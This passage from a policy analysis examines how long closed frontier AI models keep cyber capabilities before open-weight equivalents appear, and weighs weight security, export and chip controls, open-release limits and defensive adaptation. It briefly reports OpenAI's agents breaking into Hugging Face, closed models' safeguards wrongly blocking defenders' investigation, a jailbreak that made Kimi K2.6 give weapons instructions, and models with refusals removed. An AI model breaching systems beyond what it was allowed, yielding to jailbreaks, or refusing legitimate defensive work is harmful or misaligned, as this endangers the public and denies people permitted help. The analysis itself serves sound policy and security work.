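Defenders used the interval to find and fix vulnerabilities. The rise in disclosed vulnerabilities in April and May came largely from companies fixing their own products before outsiders could run anything like Mythos on them. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for errors in a staging copy of its research platform, and fixed several. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* reported that Chichester, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said government teams were finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have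 taken weeks or months to find.

They hadn't finished when the open models arrived. So many critical vulnerabilities became public in October 2026, including PHP2Shell and another in the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were strained. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also had a major security incident late in the month, though Lambert notes that the crypto industry has a long history of hacks.

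A disclosure usually means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, so a surge in disclosures is partly good news. It also endangers anyone slow to install the fixes, because attackers learn of the flaws at the same time. The surge came about two months after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but Lambert doesn't attribute it to that model, and defenders with access to better closed models could have produced much of it.

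A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. He thought that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that little had visibly changed, though it had been out for more than a month. He thought a leak would have increased the number of incidents, but would have looked more like an acceleration than a new kind of risk. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

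By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by this, but he was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive change in how it works, and gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI, for instance, had used GLM-5.3 to produce a working attack on Firefox that could take files from a user's computer, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. Wiblin's view had also shifted, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he put himself at "50/50".

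Neither Lambert's original argument nor his reassessment accounts for the repairs made in the almost five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, many of them by companies that had used Mythos itself. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability before any of that work, so the lack of visible harm in September is poor evidence about what would have happened. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since RAND found that most advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years. Lambert may well be right that a leak would have been survivable, but the number of serious flaws that companies found in April and May suggests that the head start was worth having.

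### A harder range, and the next interval

By December, frontier models were well ahead of Mythos. AISI had spent five months building a tougher range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Security specialists reviewed its design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI planted no route through the range, to see whether a model could find a way in by itself.

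GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. The median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The running cost of the same result therefore fell about 2.6-fold between the two versions, and $168 would deter hardly any attacker who had such a model.

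AISI attached several caveats to these results. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no human security team to notice the attack and respond, and AISI had disabled one important Windows defence because it didn't work well in the simulation. A network setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they began as if someone had already broken in, although they had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's plan to correct this and to test starting points both inside and outside the network. The results are good evidence that the Astra models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but they don't show that the models could get in or avoid a competent security team.

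Irregular, a separate evaluator, also found a large improvement. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on the hard challenges of one test rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

A copy of Mythos stolen in April would by now be well behind on networks like Zero Energy. AISI didn't report trying Mythos on Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there suggests that it takes more skill than the models of mid-2026 had. The copy would be just as dangerous as before to the small, weakly defended networks that Mythos could already handle, unless their owners have improved their defences.

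Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to GPT-6 Astra's "during 2027", citing AISI's reporting of a 4-to-6-month lag. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* notes that Astra came out five months after Mythos, which puts its release in September 2026. Haigh's lag would put the release of a comparable open-weight model between January and March 2027, and the 7.6-month lag from the worked calculation would put it in late April.

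Both dates depend on open developers continuing to publish their strongest hacking models. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3, but Moonshot and Tencent have since reduced their models' cyber abilities. China's proposed export controls could also stop some releases. AISI could check the forecast directly by running each leading open model on a corrected version of Zero Energy.

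## Choosing controls that fit the time available

The leading closed models of 2025 and early 2026 typically had a free equivalent seven to eight months after release. A control is worthwhile only if it changes how long an actor must wait for that equivalent or helps people use the time. Security makes a would-be thief wait like everyone else. Limits on open release and on distillation can lengthen the wait, chip controls reduce what an actor can train or run in the meantime, and defensive work uses that time to prepare. Each control can also stop working without anyone noticing, so whoever runs it should decide in advance what would count as failure.

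### Securing the weights

Protecting weights does not change the frontier's pace, the catch-up rate or the open-weight lag. In the worked calculation, it delays a rival state or a small group by at most 7.6 months, though the delay can be longer for a skill that open developers withhold.

How much security this takes depends on the thief. RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should be able to withstand:

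| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Independent layers of security | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | none specified | Multifactor login, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | none specified | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | 2 | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard |
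| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | Weights on a fully isolated network, except those in production use |

A developer worried about criminals or a competitor needs SL3, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Keeping out a rival state requires SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly the state wants the model. A leading state can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 addresses, but it reserves the kind SL5 addresses for a handful of targets, which could well include a leading developer's best model.

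In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An estimate of how long controls would delay a state should therefore allow for a fair chance that the state already has the weights.

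The experts also argued over limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The expected wait for a free model suggests how strict a limit has to be. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K2.5 takes up 1.04 terabytes, and 7.6 months is about 2 × 10^7 seconds. To make copying the model last that long, the limit would have to be

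1.04 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 2 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 52,000 bytes a second

A thief working at that speed would finish about when a free equivalent appeared. At four bytes per token, the limit allows about 13,000 tokens of ordinary output a second, which might be enough for a research group but probably not for a popular commercial service. If the developer limits each server separately, a thief with access to 100 servers could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in just over two days. Strict limits therefore suit an unreleased model that runs in one or two places, which is also the kind most worth stealing.

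### When months of secrecy are worth the cost

RAND warns that some security measures could take years to put in place. A measure that takes two years can't protect today's model, which will probably have a free equivalent long before then, so the developer has to judge the measure by the models it expects to have in two years. Because of these long lead times, RAND suggests that a developer in a hurry start on the slowest measures at once instead of completing the lower security levels first.

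Most security spending protects a succession of models, so it makes sense to compare yearly costs with yearly benefits:

yearly benefit = fall in the yearly chance of theft × months bought × harm per month of early access

Suppose, for illustration, that better security cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 5% a year, and that each month of early access does $100 million of harm. If a thief would gain 7.6 months of early access, the benefit is 0.15 × 7.6 × $100 million, or $114 million a year. If the model has a dangerous skill that open developers withhold for three years, the benefit rises to $540 million a year. RAND did not price its security levels, so it is hard to say which of them would cost less than the harm they prevent.

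The harm per month also depends on whose losses are included. A developer loses sales when a competitor steals its model, but other people bear most of the harm when a criminal steals it. A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on keeping out criminals, which is the main argument for a legal requirement.

Once a free model equals a protected one in every skill that matters, protecting that model adds nothing, and the developer can move its effort to newer weights. It is harder to tell whether protection has failed before then. One warning sign would be a follower matching an unreleased model much sooner than its chips and methods should allow. Another would be a rise in theft attempts that came close to succeeding, which would show that attackers were improving faster than the defences. Representative Khanna's 2026 letters, which asked five American developers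 to report every known attempt to steal their weights, could help detect such a rise if the companies answered regularly. Neither sign would reveal a careful state that stole a model and used it quietly.

### Fixed and moving legal thresholds

A legal requirement has to define which models it covers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, tried to do this with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Officials would normally have refused licences for destinations outside the United States and 18 partners such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule put no new restrictions on using such a model over the internet.

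The bureau chose 10^26 operations because weaker models were already stored all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. It used compute as a stand-in for performance and accepted that better measures might appear. But the capability that a fixed amount of compute can produce soon changes. The table shows how many operations it would take to match a 10^26-operation model from January 2025 at three catch-up rates, g.

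| Years after the rule | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

At the working rate of 10, by January 2027 a developer could use a hundredth of the threshold compute to train a model as capable as those the rule was written to cover. Models just under the threshold also keep improving, since each year's methods get more out of the same compute. The bureau counted fine-tuning towards the total but left out data collection and curation, which probably account for much of the recent progress.

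Specialised models can fall far below any such threshold. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about 10^20 operations to train, a millionth of the threshold. They expect similar tools to matter for biological weapons.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep the same capability covered, but it would also require many more developers to get licenses. At the prices in the worked calculation, 10^25 operations cost about $21 million and 10^23 cost $210,000. By the third year, officials would be licensing small companies and university groups, probably for a capability that anyone could already download, so a falling threshold is practical for a year or two at most.

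The bureau did include one threshold that rose as open-weight models improved. A closed model needed no licence if the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy judged it less powerful than the best open-weight model. The bureau reasoned that nobody planning to misuse a model would divert a closed one when a better one was free. The exemption tied the end of a model's controls to its free-match date. If officials had agreed with Epoch's index, the controls would typically have stopped applying to a leading model seven to eight months after its release.

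However, the exemption could only release models from control, so a closed model that was better than any free one stayed uncontrolled if it had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. A comparison of general ability could also have released a model that was weaker than the free ones overall but better at tasks such as designing pathogens.

A better rule would cover any closed model that beats the best free one at a specified dangerous skill, whatever its training compute. Officials can apply this rule only after someone has tested the model, but a developer sets its compute budget before training begins. A compute threshold therefore still helps officials decide which models to test, if it is low and they revise it often. China's draft export list of October 2026 combines the two approaches, using the same compute figure of 10^26 and a top-ten ranking test that becomes harder to meet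 as the best models improve.

### The rule's withdrawal and what followed

American exporters never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it wouldn't enforce it. According to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. None of these objections was about how the rule decided which weights to control. In March 2026 the Commerce Department ruled out a return to what it called a "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" rule, as Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reported.

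The formal withdrawal came in November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule's main measures concern chips and data centres, so it seems to leave closed weights without a general licensing requirement.

In the meantime, the government had controlled two models by name. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them. Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter, two weeks later, exempted some trusted partners. Foreign access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions.

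This was stricter than the Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted access over the internet. Naming models avoids the threshold problem, because officials can choose a model based on what it can do. But other developers can't tell from an unpublished letter what would bring their own models under control or what would end that control. They could learn both from a published test that compares a model with the best free one.

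### Limits on open release

Limiting open release lengthens the open-weight lag. If developers everywhere stopped publishing strong models, secrecy would hold off someone with $21 million to spend on training for about one more year, and someone with $210,000 for about three more. An American ban alone would add almost no delay, because the free models that matched former leaders came from China. According to Mondaq, Chinese models processed about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in mid-2026.

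In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that open models help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't sign, and days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. Both sides have commercial interests. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sell computing that people use to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

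One incident supports the companies' argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead. However, a closed developer could also meet this need by giving verified defenders a less restricted version of its model.

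Other evidence supports Amodei's doubts. Mindgard, a security company, spent a week getting Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 to ignore its restrictions, and the model then produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. This does not show that the instructions would have worked. Testers have broken the safeguards of closed models too, but the developer of a closed model can then repair them for every user. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a term for models whose refusals somebody has removed.

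The Bureau of Industry and Security did not control open weights in its 2025 rule because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It cited safety research by small groups and the products, such as translation tools, that small companies build on open models. That judgement depends on what the best open model can do, so it needs regular review.

A blanket ban would give up these benefits to control a few dangerous skills. Delaying a particular release or leaving out one skill would be more proportionate. A delay gives defenders as much extra time as the developer waits, unless somebody else publishes an equal model first. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing its weights, so defenders gained two weeks at most. To check whether leaving out a skill has worked, evaluators should take a copy of the model, remove its refusals, train it a little further,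 and then test it. If that copy can do the dangerous task, the limit has failed, even if the original behaves safely.

### Limits on distillation

Blocking distillation lowers the catch-up rate. It also lengthens the open-weight lag, because open-weight developers are among the followers. The allowance for a follower that loses access to the leader's outputs is six months. Developers can try to block distillation by checking customers' identities, closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning.

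Legal penalties are slower. By the time a government has established who distilled which model, the follower has probably finished its own, and a fine doesn't remove what that model has learned. A penalty might deter the next campaign if the company has something to lose in the country that imposes it, such as customers or access to chips.

Cutting off foreign customers altogether would be the most thorough method, but the June letter to Anthropic shows how much harm it can do. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that America's ability to switch off its models overnight would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Customers who fear a cut-off may prefer a Chinese model they can download, which would help the developers that the restriction was supposed to slow.

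The open-weight gap can be used to test whether limits on distillation are working. The top score on Epoch's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a six-month setback for followers should widen the gap by about 7 points, from 8 to 15. That change would be well outside Epoch's margin of error. If the gap is still near 8 a year after the leaders close access, the followers have either found a way around the limits or replaced the data.

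### Chip controls

Chip controls reduce the compute an actor can use to train or run models. They remain effective longer against frontier training than against matching a fixed capability, because frontier training takes more compute every year while matching a fixed capability takes less.

The November 2026 rule illustrates the difference. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the worked calculation. In a year, 750 of them perform

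750 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

Matching a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations would keep them busy for decades, but the wait shrinks quickly at a catch-up rate of 10:

| Age of the model to be matched | Operations needed | Training time on 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| new | 5 × 10^26 | 53 years |
| 1 year | 5 × 10^25 | 5.3 years |
| 2 years | 5 × 10^24 | 6.3 months |
| 3 years | 5 × 10^23 | 19 days |

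A company that stays under the threshold and has the engineers and data can therefore match today's best model in two to three years, but it would fall further behind the newest one. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year, as in the "meek models" comparison, then after two years their latest run would take more than 1,300 years to repeat on 750 chips.

Large-scale use also needs many chips, since running twice as many jobs at once takes roughly twice as many chips. For example, 750 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold 31 copies of Kimi K2.5, one per group of 24 chips, and run about 2,700 jobs at the same time. That is plenty for a criminal campaign or a research group but far too little for a large country's businesses.

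The new rule may limit use less than these figures suggest. WilmerHale explains that the bureau counts chips within one data centre or across centres that share workloads "as a unified whole". A company might therefore be able to run separate jobs at several unconnected centres and stay below the threshold at each. It would struggle to train a large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

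Earlier controls failed because companies based in China, which couldn't buy the most advanced chips, could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Imports out of proportion to a country's own needs were an early sign that the controls were failing.

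The new rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to those four countries and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. It can also apply to chips already abroad if a data centre starts serving restricted companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the effect depends heavily on how many they approve.

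WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal power to control rented computing. The bureau used to advise that its rules didn't cover providing computing power, and it had supported a bill to give it this authority, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. A successful court challenge could reopen the gap, as could Chinese-made chips such as Huawei's Ascend. In May 2025, the bureau warned companies about using Ascend chips. If a restricted company trained a new model at the frontier's current scale, that would be the clearest evidence that the controls no longer worked, wherever its chips came from.

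Cloud companies can help directly against a thief that has no chips of its own. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these companies check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and develop ways to shut down harmful models quickly. These measures could stop somebody from renting hundreds of chips to run a stolen model, but they are much less likely to catch someone who needs only eight.

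### Using the time for defence

Pilz and colleagues want governments to use the critical period before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for wider access. Leading developers would share their test results, and governments would pay for defensive tools that the market doesn't provide. Some defences also need legal permission. A cybersecurity system may have to enter sensitive networks and act without human approval, and detecting AI-driven manipulation may require monitoring private messages. Negotiating these permissions could take most of the critical period, so governments should settle them before it begins.

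Defenders can also gain time by starting earlier. Suppose they need D months to prepare, secrecy delays attackers by M months from release, and defenders learn of the capability a months before release. They are then exposed for

D − (M + a) months

If defenders need 12 months to prepare, keeping the weights secret gives them 7.6 months and advance notice gives them another two, they are exposed for the remaining 2.4 months. All of these figures except the 7.6 are invented. Giving trusted defenders two more months' notice reduces the exposure by as much as keeping the weights secret for two more months, and may cost much less. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave companies this kind of head start, though they hadn't finished their repairs when open models caught up.

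The defensive approach, often called adaptation, accepts that a capability will spread and tries to limit the damage, while nonproliferation tries to stop the spread. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued for nonproliferation in 2025 on the grounds that a single diversion of weights could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do. This is true, but permanent access adds little once anyone can download an equal model, as the bureau's exemption implied. The bureau also expected its controls to leave time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread, which is an argument for using delay to help adaptation.

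The two approaches therefore conflict less than their names suggest while a capability is new. But once the delay ends, supporters of adaptation would rely on the defences already built, whereas supporters of nonproliferation would look for a further restriction. For most cyber capabilities, adaptation seems the better choice, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and further restrictions would have to cover more and more developers.

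### When attackers have the advantage

Adaptation is much weaker where a capability favours attackers. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, which found that the balance between attack and defence varied widely across military technologies and that missiles probably favoured attack. Pilz and colleagues suspect that attackers also have the advantage in biology, where extra months would help little if defenders spent them only on running a better model.

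Defenders can still make it harder to turn a model's advice into a weapon. Pilz and colleagues propose controls on laboratory equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work even after the weights are public, because an attacker still needs the equipment and DNA. Inspectors could check whether the screening works by placing test orders for dangerous sequences.

If no adequate defence exists, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development, for example by banning certain lines of research. Leading developers could also pause together, but only while few others can build such a model. At a catch-up rate of 10, a model that costs $1 billion to train can be trained for $10 million two years later, even if chips get no cheaper. A longer pause would need international agreement and strict oversight of computing power, and Pilz and colleagues doubt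 that even this would give full control.

Heim and Pilz therefore advise governments to prepare ways of delaying such capabilities, including tighter control of compute, before governments need them. Strict security and limits on open release are also easiest to justify for these capabilities, since there may be no later defence to make up for a lost month.
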